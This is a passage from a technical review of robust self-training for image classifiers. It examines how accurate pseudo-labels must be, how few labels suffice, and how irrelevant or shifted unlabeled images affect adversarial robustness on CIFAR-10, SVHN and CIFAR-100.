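These certificates cover much smaller changes than the attacks in the other experiments allow. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Even if the classifier gave all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same class, the method with σ = 0.25 could certify a radius of only about 0.8. It therefore cannot confirm any of the robust accuracies at 8/255.

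Salman, Yang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Attacking the smoothed classifier itself during training raised certified accuracy, and adding the 500K set raised it further.

### Results since 2020

By 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of generated images instead of images mined from the web. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack that year, eight points above the best 2020 result with mined images. Generated images avoid the shortage of relevant photographs in Tiny Images, but the networks were also larger and trained with more computation, so the eight points do not measure the advantage of generated images over mined ones.

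## How accurate must the teacher's labels be?

Nobody knows how many of the pseudo-labels in the 500K set are wrong, because no one has labeled those images by hand. To measure how much wrong labels hurt the student's performance, researchers take images that have true labels and hide those labels. They train one student on the teacher's pseudo-labels for these images and another, the supervised oracle, on the true labels, then compare how well the two perform.

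### Nearly perfect labels on SVHN

SVHN suits this test because its 531,000 extra images come with labels. Carmon and colleagues trained a teacher on the 73,000 ordinary training images to a standard accuracy of 96.6%. It mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images, which are easier than the test images. They then trained WRN-16-8 students to resist changes of up to 4/255 and tested them with a 100-step PGD attack with ten restarts. They avoided the usual 8/255 because training at that size gave weak and inconsistent results on SVHN, and accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps.

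| Training images | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points with pseudo-labels and by 11.1 points with true labels, so the pseudo-labels gave 96% of the benefit. The remaining 0.4 points are only slightly more than the variation between training runs.

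The noise-based students gave a similar result. The table below shows their certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii. At a radius of zero, certified accuracy is the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

| Training images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.22 | Radius 0.435 | Radius 0.555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 90.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| The same, plus pseudo-labeled images | 93.2% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
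| The same, plus images with true labels | 93.6% | 84.9% | 70.0% | 59.8% |

Pseudo-labels gave between 89% and 94% of the gain at every radius.

The same pseudo-labels were much less useful in ordinary training. They raised standard accuracy from the teacher's 96.6% to 97.1%, less than a third of the gain from true labels, which raised it to 98.2%. An ordinary student is already about as accurate as its teacher, so it has little to gain from the teacher's labels. By contrast, the robust network trained on 73,000 images had a standard accuracy of only 94.7%, so the teacher's labels were more accurate than its own predictions.

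However, SVHN is a weak test of the theory. In the two-class Gaussian model, a student trained on labels with an error rate p needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many images as it would with true labels. At an error rate of 1.6%, that is about 7% more, which is too small an increase to make a visible difference when there are already half a million images. The result agrees with the theory, but it would also agree with one in which wrong labels did considerably more harm.

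### Few labels on CIFAR-10

Uesato and colleagues made the task harder by keeping only 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10. They used up to 32,000 unlabeled images and set aside another 10,000 for validation. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 unlabeled images, with a perturbation size of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran short experiments on CIFAR-10 that limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

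| Experiment | Labeled images only | With unlabeled images | Supervised oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.435 | 47.3% | 66.3% | 70.3% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.87 | 32.7% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 94% |

The last column differs from the paper's claims. Uesato and colleagues reported that UAT++ captured over 95% of the improvement from true labels, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. Those percentages match the accuracy of UAT++ divided by the accuracy of the oracle, a ratio that counts robustness from the labeled images as part of the improvement from the unlabeled ones. Measured from the baseline, the benefit without true labels is 6% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 9% smaller on SVHN, instead of about 2%.

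The bottom row also swaps two numbers that were probably misprinted. The paper gives 55.2% for UAT and 53.9% for the oracle, which would mean that pseudo-labels work better than true ones. But the same passage describes a gain of 21 points and a little over 90% of the oracle's improvement, and both fit only if the numbers are swapped.

The first two rows use 20-step FGSM, a weak attack, so their accuracies are probably too high. The comparison between UAT++ and the oracle should be more reliable than the accuracies, since a stronger attack would lower accuracy for both.

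### Making the teacher worse on purpose

These experiments compare one teacher's labels with perfect labels. To find out how inaccurate a teacher can be, Uesato and colleagues varied its error rate. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and used the first half only to train teachers. They gave the student the second half, which had 4,000 images with true labels and 16,000 whose labels included some errors.

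They produced the wrong labels in two ways. In the first, they changed true labels at random to one of the nine other classes. In the second, they used real teachers' mistakes, which, unlike random ones, tend to follow a pattern. These teachers were trained on between 500 and 20,000 images, and their error rates ranged from 48% down to 7%.

With random errors, robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%. At 50% it had fallen by less than ten points. At the highest level of noise, the student was still 8.0 points more robust than the best network trained without unlabeled images. With real teachers, robust accuracy was about the same at error rates of 7% and 23%. Even with a teacher that was wrong on 48% of the images, the student kept an advantage of 6.3 points. (The study's conclusion credits the 8.0-point gain to a teacher with nearly 50% error, but according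 to its own analysis that figure belongs to the random errors.)

Wrong labels can still do harm. If random noise reduced the gain by just under ten points, to 8.0, correct labels would have produced a gain of almost 18 points. The noise could therefore have removed more than half of the gain.

Labels that are half wrong carry no information in the two-class Gaussian model, but a student can still learn something from them when there are ten classes. If half the truck images keep their label and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes, "truck" is still nine times as common among them as any other label. A real teacher's mistakes are concentrated in fewer classes, which may be why they did slightly more damage than random mistakes at similar error rates.

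When Uesato and colleagues ran the same test with ordinary training, each additional percentage point of teacher error lowered the student's standard accuracy by 0.78 points. At that rate, switching from a teacher with 7% error to one with 48% error would lower accuracy by about 32 points. Random errors did much less harm in ordinary training too, so ordinary and adversarial training differ most clearly when the errors come from real teachers.

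### How few labels are enough?

In practice, teachers with high error rates have usually been trained on too few labeled images. When Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 4,000 to 2,000 and then to 1,000, the robust accuracy of UAT++ fell from 54.1% to 51.9% and then to 47.7%. With 1,000 labels, the 32,000 unlabeled images were still very useful, but the student was almost eight points behind the oracle.

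Carmon and colleagues trained teachers on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They added the rest of CIFAR-10 to the 500K set as unlabeled images, so the student always had the same 550,000 images. With 8,000 labels, it was about as robust as the published TRADES network, which had used all 50,000. With 2,000 labels it was only about two points worse. The noise-based students also needed only 8,000 labels to match the certified accuracy of the network trained on the full labeled set. (These results are somewhat optimistic, because the selection of the 500K set had used every label.)

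These results are impressive compared with TRADES, but less so compared with RST's own best result. With all 50,000 labels, the student reached 62.5%, about seven points above TRADES. The student with 8,000 labels lost most of that lead, and the one with 2,000 was about nine points below the best result. Label quality apparently mattered a good deal here, even though in Uesato and colleagues' noise study robust accuracy barely changed with the error rate.

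The training settings may explain some of the loss. If labeled images still filled half of every batch, the student saw each of the 2,000 labeled images about 2,500 times, which could have led to overfitting. The number of images may also be a reason. The students in the noise study had only 20,000 images, too few for high robustness however accurate the labels, while these students had 550,000. When images are plentiful, the teacher's mistakes are more likely to limit the student.

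Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, reported results for UAT++ with even fewer labels. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their training set had about 45,000 images, so 1% of the labels is roughly 450. The last column is robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack.

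| Share of images with labels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.87% | 11.25% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 31.79% | 17.93% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 41.47% | 22.29% | 54% |
| 1% | 49.75% | 27.16% | 55% |
| 5% | 70.41% | 42.69% | 61% |
| 10% | 76.34% | 46.11% | 60% |

Robust accuracy drops by only 3.4 points when the share of labels used falls from 10% to 5%, but by another 15.5 points when it falls from 5% to 1%. With 0.1%, or four or five labels per class, the network is barely better than guessing. A few hundred labels are clearly not enough for an ordinary teacher on CIFAR-10, though pseudo-labels don't stop working at any single error rate.

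The problem begins sooner when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues found that increasing the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to about 50% lowered standard accuracy by around 30% and robustness by around 20%, presumably in relative terms. A ResNet-18 trained with all the labels still misclassifies more than 20% of CIFAR-100 images. With less than a tenth of the labels, existing methods often got more than 45% of pseudo-labels wrong.

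### Is label quality the bottleneck?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, had drawn a much less reassuring conclusion than Uesato and colleagues. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and trained many small ResNet-10 networks, varying the number of unlabeled images and the share given correct pseudo-labels. One network, for example, trained on 20,000 pseudo-labeled images, 87% of them labeled correctly. They repeated these experiments with TRADES and with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

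For a fixed number of images, more accurate labels improved both standard and robust accuracy significantly. Label quality mattered more as the number of images grew, because a larger set increased both the benefit of accurate labels and the harm from inaccurate ones. This fits the contrast between the noise study with 20,000 images and the experiment with 550,000. However, the attacks in this grid had only five or ten steps, so the robust accuracies are even less reliable than those from 20-step FGSM.

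Zhang, Han and colleagues argued more broadly for concentrating on labels, which they thought had the most room for improvement. They considered collecting unlabeled images routine and thought robust training methods were close to their limits, with TRADES at around 50% on CIFAR-10.

Their judgment about training methods turned out to be wrong, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen to about 74% by 2024. Label quality probably wasn't the main bottleneck when all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels were available. Their argument is much stronger for 4,000 labels or fewer, and the later CIFAR-100 results support it.

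### Does the smoothness loss explain the tolerance?

Uesato and colleagues attributed the tolerance for wrong labels to the smoothness loss, because training on even a mislabeled image can help keep the student's predictions stable. If they are right, wrong labels should lower the student's standard accuracy but barely affect its stability.

The SVHN results closely fit this prediction. With labeled images alone, the network classified 19.4% of test images correctly when they were unaltered but incorrectly when they were altered. The extra images reduced this share to 11.1%, whether they had true labels or pseudo-labels. The 0.4-point advantage of true labels therefore came entirely from classifying more unaltered images correctly.

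The results for UAT++ with few labels show the same pattern under more severe conditions. As the share of labels used rose from 0.2% to 10%, standard accuracy more than doubled, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack remained between 54% and 61%. Poor labels greatly reduced robust accuracy, mainly by making the network worse at recognizing images.

The explanation works less well on CIFAR-10 with all the labels. RST's robust accuracy was 7.1 points higher than the published TRADES network's. Its standard accuracy was 4.8 points higher, and the share of images it classified correctly only before they were altered was 2.3 points smaller, so about two thirds of the gain came from better classification of unaltered images. The pseudo-labels must have contributed to that improvement, because training the student only for consistency on the same images helped much less.

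Part of the tolerance may have a simpler cause. A robust CIFAR-10 network resists attacks on only about half of the test images, presumably the easier ones. A teacher with a moderate error rate makes most of its mistakes on difficult images, where the student would probably fail under attack even with correct labels. This could explain why robust accuracy was about the same whether the teacher was wrong 7% or 23% of the time. It would not explain the tolerance for random errors, which affect easy images as often as difficult ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add the same number of wrong labels to easy images in one run and to difficult images in another.

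### Better teachers

The teachers in these experiments learned only from labeled images. Carmon and colleagues expected that training the teacher with semi-supervised learning would give significantly better results when labels are scarce, and called their results "only a crude lower bound" for that case. Uesato and colleagues combined UAT with one such method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation, but saw no significant improvement in robust accuracy.

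The simplest way to use the pool is to have the teacher label the images, train again on those it is most confident about, and then label the rest. Zhang, Han and colleagues found that this made pseudo-labels more accurate, but a network has trouble correcting its own mistakes. If it confidently labels a truck as a car, it trains on that label and becomes even more confident.

They therefore tried training two networks that see the labeled images in different orders and are trained to make the same predictions on the unlabeled ones. Each network can correct some of the other's mistakes as long as the two remain different, but they gradually became almost identical, which removed the benefit. In the final method, robust co-training, each network also trains on adversarial examples made to fool the other, which keeps the networks different. Zhang, Han and colleagues reported that it significantly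 outperformed RST in standard and robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The 2019 work on co-training had already addressed the problem of poor pseudo-labels, although Wu and colleagues wrote that earlier research had overlooked it. Their method, SNORD, trains the teacher with established semi-supervised algorithms such as FixMatch. FixMatch takes the network's prediction on a slightly altered image and, if the prediction is confident enough, trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily distorted version.

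They reported that SNORD reached 90% of the robust accuracy of TRADES trained on all the labels, measured by AutoAttack. It needed less than 0.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on TinyImageNet-200 (photographs in 200 classes). On CIFAR-10 that is fewer than 50 labels. UAT++ reached 11.25% with about as many.

SNORD also changes how the student learns, so the improvement does not come from better labels alone. But when Wu and colleagues changed only the teacher on CIFAR-100, the semi-supervised teacher still produced significantly better students than the teacher from an earlier method.

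Robust pretraining is another way to train with few labels. The network first learns stable features from unlabeled images, then uses labels only to attach classes to those features. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ACL, a method of this kind, reached 46.18% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels. UAT++ needed ten times as many labels to reach 46.11%. On CIFAR-100, however, methods that combined pretraining with soft labels had the lowest standard accuracy when fewer than 5% of the images had labels.

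### Softer labels

A pseudo-label in RST is a single class, even if the teacher gave two classes nearly equal probability. A soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities, so an image might be labeled 60% truck and 40% car. As a further reason to soften labels in adversarial training, Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that an adversarial change can distort what an image shows, so a label that is correct for the original may be partly wrong for the altered version. They also mention a study that added noise during training to reduce robust overfitting.

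SNORD mixes a soft label with a single class:

$$\hat y = \lambda\, p(x) + (1-\lambda)\, y_0$$

Here p(x) is the teacher's list of class probabilities, and λ sets its weight. For a labeled image, y₀ is the true class. For an unlabeled image, the program samples y₀ from p(x) instead of always taking the most probable class.

Suppose the teacher gives an image 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for car, and λ is 0.5. In six draws out of ten, y₀ is truck and the target becomes 0.8 truck and 0.2 car. In the other four, y₀ is car and the target becomes 0.3 truck and 0.7 car. The student is no longer trained to predict the teacher's first choice with certainty.

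Wu and colleagues describe this as a way to sharpen the teacher's predictions while allowing for its mistakes. But the average target over many draws is 0.6 truck and 0.4 car, the same as the original soft label. Because the classification loss is linear in the target, its average is also the same. If the program makes a new draw each time it uses an image, any advantage over ordinary soft labels on unlabeled images must therefore come from the randomness of the draws.

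The teacher in SNORD also continues to train, so the student's targets change over time, as they do in UAT-OT. But SNORD's targets come from an ordinary classifier instead of the less accurate robust student.

Softening the labels does not necessarily help. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues spread some of each label's probability evenly across the other classes, and robust accuracy fell slightly. Their teacher was wrong on only 4% of CIFAR-10 test images, so there was little error to correct, and an even spread does not indicate which other class is plausible.

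### Foundation models as teachers

A teacher does not have to resist attacks or have any connection to the student's training data, so it could be a large pretrained model. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts, can classify images given only the class names. Such a zero-shot teacher needs no labeled images, but its accuracy varies by task.

Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, proposed a way to limit the harm when a foundation model's labels are inaccurate. Their network has two output layers that share features. One learns the target task by semi-supervised learning, and the other learns to predict the foundation model's labels. Wrong labels can therefore influence the features but do not directly train the layer that gives the final answer. Across eight datasets of images, text and sound, the method reduced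 errors by up to 56% compared with ordinary semi-supervised learning.

Chung and Chen compared it with doubly robust self-training, an earlier method that corrects the loss instead of the network:

$$L = L_{\text{true}}(\text{labeled}) - L_{\text{pseudo}}(\text{labeled}) + L_{\text{pseudo}}(\text{all})$$

Each term is an average over the images in parentheses. If the pseudo-labels are accurate, the first two terms cancel and the student effectively trains on all the images. If the pseudo-labels are bad, the last two terms tend to cancel, leaving only the term with the true labels. "Robust" here means robust to bad pseudo-labels, not to attacks. The correction needs enough labeled images to estimate how misleading the pseudo-labels are.

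Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. *RCPN* (2025), a method for adapting CLIP without labels, weights each pseudo-label by whether similar images have the same one. According to the paper, a common alternative is confidence filtering, which discards uncertain labels, but CLIP's predictions often become unreliable on images unlike those it was trained on. Filtering has another drawback for robust training, because it removes difficult images that could still have trained the student to keep its predictions stable.

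Semi-supervised learning does not always produce a better teacher when a foundation model is available. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) includes experiments with CLIP fine-tuned on six image tasks, each with two different numbers of labels. The semi-supervised method FixMatch beat fine-tuning on the labeled images alone in only five of the twelve cases. On retinal scans with the larger number of labels, FixMatch scored 44.09%, and fine-tuning without the unlabeled images scored 58.15%.

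The 2025 results measure accuracy on unaltered inputs, so they show how accurate a teacher might be but not how robust its student would become. Chung and Chen left out CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the source of most of the evidence for robust self-training, because semi-supervised methods already come close to the best possible accuracy on them with few labels. A better teacher would probably make more difference on tasks like CIFAR-100, where even a network trained on every label is wrong about a fifth of the time.

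## When do images unlike the test images help, and when do they harm?

The experiments with hidden labels mostly used unlabeled images from the same classes as the test images. Every extra SVHN image shows a digit, and every CIFAR-10 image shows one of ten classes. Images collected from the web may not belong to any of the classes in the task.

An image can differ from the test images in style or in class. A line drawing of a truck and a photograph of a whole row of trucks both differ from CIFAR-10 in style, and the people who labeled CIFAR-10 would have rejected both. "Truck" is still the right label for them, so the student can learn from them. A photograph of a church has no right label in CIFAR-10, but the teacher still assigns it one of the ten classes. The relevant fraction, α, is the share of images that belong to the task's classes, regardless of style. Few experiments separate the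 two kinds of difference, because images mined from the web usually have both.

### What irrelevant images cost in theory

Carmon and colleagues worked out the cost of irrelevant data in the two-class Gaussian model. A fraction α of the m unlabeled examples comes from the two classes, as before. The rest are pure noise centered on zero and contain no information about μ. The teacher labels all of them, and the student averages all of them:

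$$\theta_{\text{student}} \;\approx\; \alpha(1-2p)\,\mu \;+\; \text{noise of standard deviation } \sigma/\sqrt m \text{ per coordinate}$$

Irrelevant examples reduce the signal to α times its original size but add as much noise as relevant ones. To restore the signal-to-noise ratio, the student needs 1/α² times as many unlabeled examples in total, and so 1/α times as many relevant ones. When half the pool is irrelevant, the student needs four times as many images, including twice as many relevant ones.

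The table applies the formula to the earlier worked example, where a student needed about 3,000 unlabeled examples when all of them were relevant. The last column gives the size of the pool if someone could remove every irrelevant example before training.

| Relevant fraction α | Unlabeled examples needed | Relevant ones among them | Pool needed with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
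| 0.8 | 4,700 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.2 | 75,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The same formula shows why both 2019 groups had to filter Tiny Images. If about 500,000 of its 79 million images are relevant, α is about 0.006. The whole unfiltered collection would then help only about as much as 3,000 relevant images.

Carmon and colleagues' Theorem 3 states the result formally. The expected robust error is at most 0.1% when

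$$m \;\ge\; n_0\,\frac{288\,\epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

and for some μ it is at least ½(1 − 1/d), or almost 50%, when

$$m \;\le\; n_0\,\frac{c\,\epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

Both parts require the dimension to be large enough for the given ε and α. Because 1/α² appears in both, no better proof could remove that factor from the number of examples self-training needs. But the second part covers only this form of self-training, so a method that ignored irrelevant examples might need fewer.

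The theorem gives little information about actual numbers of images. The constant c in the proof is below 1/50,000, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 15 million. In the worked example, the second bound would apply only to pools of less than one image.

The theorem also assumes that irrelevant examples are uninformative. Carmon and colleagues note that similar conclusions hold if these examples cluster around some other point, as long as its direction is nearly perpendicular to μ. In a task that separates dogs from trucks, photographs of foxes would probably violate this condition, because foxes look much more like dogs than trucks.

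### Mixing in random images

To test how relevance matters with real images, Carmon and colleagues drew 500,000 random images from Tiny Images, after removing those too close to CIFAR-10 test images. Few of them showed any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They mixed these images with the 500K set in different proportions, keeping the total at 500,000, and trained students on each mixture. To save computation, they used a WRN-40-2, a smaller network than the one in their main experiments.

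With adversarial training, the random images alone gave almost no gain in robust accuracy but did no harm. But the noise-based version did worse than training without unlabeled images when none or 20% of the pool was relevant. Both versions improved noticeably when half the pool was relevant, and at about 80% they did nearly as well as with the full 500K set.

These percentages count the whole 500K set as relevant, but Carmon and colleagues estimated that only 90 to 95% of it was. The mixture they called 80% relevant was probably closer to 75%.

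The theory fits some of these results. By the 1/α² rule, the 80% mixture should help as much as 320,000 fully relevant images, and the 50% mixture as much as 125,000. In a separate experiment, 100,000 images from the 500K set gave roughly half the gain of all 500,000, so a noticeable gain at 50% is about what one would expect. The 20% mixture should help as much as 20,000 images, which suggests a small gain, so the rule doesn't explain why noise-based training got worse.

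*C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticized experiments that keep the total fixed in this way, because the number of relevant images falls as the share of irrelevant ones rises. The 50% mixture contained only 250,000 relevant images, so having fewer of them explains some of the lost gain. For the noise-based version, however, the irrelevant images must have done some harm themselves. The 20% mixture contained 100,000 images from the 500K set. Carmon and colleagues had found that this many images, without any random ones, improved certified accuracy on the larger network. Unless the smaller network behaves differently, the 400,000 random images lowered certified accuracy by more than the 100,000 relevant ones raised it.

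Carmon and colleagues don't explain why the two versions differ. One possible reason is that, in their standard settings, the noise-based student trained for four times as many updates and so had more chances to memorize meaningless labels.

The random images may also have done some harm that the adversarial result doesn't show. Carmon and colleagues trained the baseline with the settings from the TRADES paper, because their own settings had caused overfitting on labeled images alone. They used their own settings for the students trained on mixtures. If the random images reduced overfitting but their labels harmed the student, the two effects could have canceled out.

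In either case, the result limits the hypothesis that unlabeled images help mainly through the smoothness loss. The student was trained to keep its predictions stable on half a million random images, but its predictions became barely more stable on CIFAR-10 test images. Apparently, stability has to be learned on images fairly similar to the test images. A stricter test would apply only the smoothness loss to the random images, so that meaningless pseudo-labels could not offset its benefit.

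### Similar images can do more harm than unrelated ones

Most random images from the web are easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles, but irrelevant images that get through a filter do so because they resemble one of the classes. The mixing experiment may therefore understate the harm from a filter's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested this distinction in ordinary semi-supervised learning. They kept 40 CIFAR-10 labels, used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the unlabeled pool, and then added up to 50,000 images from other sources. They ran every test five times on a small network, WRN-28-2. The table shows standard accuracy for two of their four methods. FlexMatch is a version of FixMatch that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class.

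| 50,000 added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred other classes) | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| STL-10 (photographs, mostly of animals and vehicles) | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.0% | 71.0% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that sources similar to CIFAR-10 generally do more harm. The FixMatch results support this, since CIFAR-100 and STL-10 lowered accuracy by eight to nine points and the other sources lowered it by one to four. The pattern is weaker with FlexMatch. CIFAR-100 was again the worst, but even pure noise lowered accuracy by eight points, and STL-10 was only one point worse than SVHN. The standard deviation across runs was usually between two and six points, so small differences are unreliable.

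They also argued that a network can be damaged without losing much accuracy. When they added SVHN digits to FixMatch's unlabeled images, accuracy barely changed, but an index of how heavily the predictions favored a few classes rose from 0.14 to 0.55. However, the index is an average over all the unlabeled images, including the digits. If the network spread its predictions for the CIFAR-10 half of the pool evenly over the ten classes and put every digit in one class, the index would be 0.63. The rise could therefore come entirely from how the network classified the digits.

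The study didn't include adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show how similar images affect robustness. Its networks also started from 40 labels, which makes them far less accurate than the teachers in robust self-training. But its results suggest a reason for caution about a filtered set, because if a filter lets in images of wolves labeled as dogs, they may do more harm than the same number of images of churches.

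### The right classes in another style

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of a milder difference. They repeated their experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels but took the 32,000 unlabeled images from the 80m@200K set instead of CIFAR-10. Images in that set needed a matching search word and a matching prediction from a network, so most of them probably showed the right class. But nobody had removed the kinds of images that CIFAR-10's labelers rejected, such as drawings and groups of objects.

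The student trained with UAT++ on the mined images reached 48.6% robust accuracy under 20-step FGSM at 8/255. That is 16.2 points higher than TRADES trained on the 4,000 labeled images alone, and 5.5 points lower than UAT++ with the same number of unlabeled images from CIFAR-10. The mined images therefore gave about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images gave.

Wrong pseudo-labels probably didn't cause the remaining gap, since students performed well even with deliberately inaccurate teachers. Uesato and colleagues suspected that label noise has little effect and that the difference between the two sources lowers performance. Selecting images by confidence may also have contributed, because 32,000 typical images may be less varied than 32,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

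### When shifted images are better

Unlabeled images from another source can also produce a more robust classifier than images from the test distribution. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* identifies settings where this happens and gives upper and lower bounds on how much such data can narrow the gap between standard and robust learning. In its experiments, unlabeled images from other domains substantially improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

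The worked example in the Gaussian model shows how a shift could help or harm. Suppose the two classes in the unlabeled data are centered on a new vector and its opposite, while the test data stay centered on μ and −μ. The noise is unchanged, and the teacher has again learned from ten labeled examples like the test data. The estimates below allow for the largest possible attack.

| Unlabeled data | Teacher's error rate on them | Examples needed for a robust error of 0.1% |
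|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test data | 16% | 3,000 |
| Class centers twice as far apart | 2% | 380 |
| Line between the centers turned by 45 degrees | 24% | 11,800 |
| Line between the centers turned by more than 70 degrees | over 36% | No number is enough |

Moving the centers apart helps because the teacher makes fewer mistakes and each example shows more clearly which direction separates the classes. Turning the line between the centers harms because the student would learn a partly wrong direction even from perfect labels. More data of the same kind reduces the noise in the student's estimate but can't correct the direction.

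SVHN may be a real example of helpful shift, because its extra images are easier than the test images and the teacher mislabeled fewer of them. But nobody compared them with an equal number of images as difficult as the test images, so it isn't clear whether the easier images worked better than those would have.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* also considers unlabeled data that differ from the test data but share some structure with them, such as sparsity, where only a few of the many coordinates distinguish the classes. Such data could help by showing which coordinates matter, even if the values of those coordinates differ from those in the test data.

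### The larger set that made things worse

Uesato and colleagues also trained 34-layer networks on all the CIFAR-10 labels together with mined sets of three sizes. The table includes two networks trained without extra images: the published TRADES network and their own version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under the MultiTargeted attack.

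| Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step FGSM | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted | Share that survives MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, adversarial training | 87.08% | 52.93% | 47.10% | 54% |
| None, TRADES | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% | 62% |
| 80m@100K | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% | 61% |
| 80m@200K | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% | 62% |
| 80m@500K | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% | 63% |

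Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered standard accuracy by 7.5 points and robust accuracy under MultiTargeted by 4.4. With 500,000 images, the network was 3.6 points less robust than the TRADES network and 1.9 points more robust than one trained with plain adversarial training, neither of which used extra images. UAT++ includes a smoothness loss that plain adversarial training lacks, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Uesato and colleagues did not report UAT++ on the labeled images alone, so we can't tell whether the 500,000 images were worse than no extra images or only worse than the smaller sets.

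The share of correct answers that survived the attack, shown in the last column, was almost the same for the 200,000-image and 500,000-image sets. Robust accuracy fell with the larger set because the network became worse at recognizing images.

Uesato and colleagues blamed the drop on the larger set having significantly more images unlike CIFAR-10. That is plausible, because a larger set must include images with lower confidence. But Carmon and colleagues' 500K set was just as large, and it raised both standard and robust accuracy.

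### Why did one set of 500,000 help and the other hurt?

The images came from the same collection, but the two groups also trained their students differently. The image-use figures in the UAT++ column are minimums, because they count only the 22,000 updates before the last scheduled learning-rate cut. The accuracies in the last row were measured under the same 20-step attack.

| | RST with the 500K set | UAT++ with 80m@500K |
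|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-28-10 | WRN-34-8 |
| Labeled and pseudo-labeled images per batch | 128 and 128 | 512 and 4,096 |
| Pseudo-labeled share of the total loss | Half | Half |
| Times training used each labeled image | About 100 | At least 225 |
| Times training used each pseudo-labeled image | About 10 | At least 180 |
| Standard accuracy | 89.7% | 78.34% |
| Robust accuracy | 63.1% | 58.04% |

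The weight of the unlabeled images can't explain the difference. Uesato and colleagues put eight times as many pseudo-labeled as labeled images in each batch, but they multiplied the loss on each pseudo-labeled image by one eighth to concentrate training on images from the test distribution. The pseudo-labeled images therefore made up half of the total loss, as in RST.

Repeated images are also an unlikely cause. The smaller sets needed no copies, so the classes with extra copies in 80m@500K apparently had at least 20,000 different images each. Filling a quota of 50,000 would then require at most 2.5 copies of each image, on average. Because 80m@200K is smaller, training used each of its images 2.5 times as often as a single copy in 80m@500K. The repeated images were therefore used no more often, on average, than the images in 80m@200K, which worked well. But the copies do mean that the largest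 set contained less new information than its size suggests.

Network capacity may have contributed. Uesato and colleagues' network was apparently too small to fit its training images under attack, and they tried deeper networks only with 80m@200K. A deeper network might have done better with 80m@500K too. But Carmon and colleagues' network did well with 500,000 images and was only slightly larger, with about 36 million weights compared with 30 million. That difference alone seems too small to account for an 11-point gap in standard accuracy.

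Another possible cause is batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using their mean and spread over the current batch. If a batch contains images from two sources, the unusual ones change how the others are scaled. Uesato and colleagues therefore processed labeled and mined images separately when they used the full CIFAR-10 training set, which helped slightly. In their experiments with few labels, combining the two groups worked better, probably because small batches give unreliable averages.

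Separate processing can cause its own problem at test time, when the network normally uses averages collected during training instead of those of the current batch. If these averages combine the labeled and mined images, they may not fit the test images, and the mismatch would be worse if the mined images were more unusual. This would lower standard accuracy. Standard accuracy did fall, but Uesato and colleagues did not report whether the stored averages contributed.

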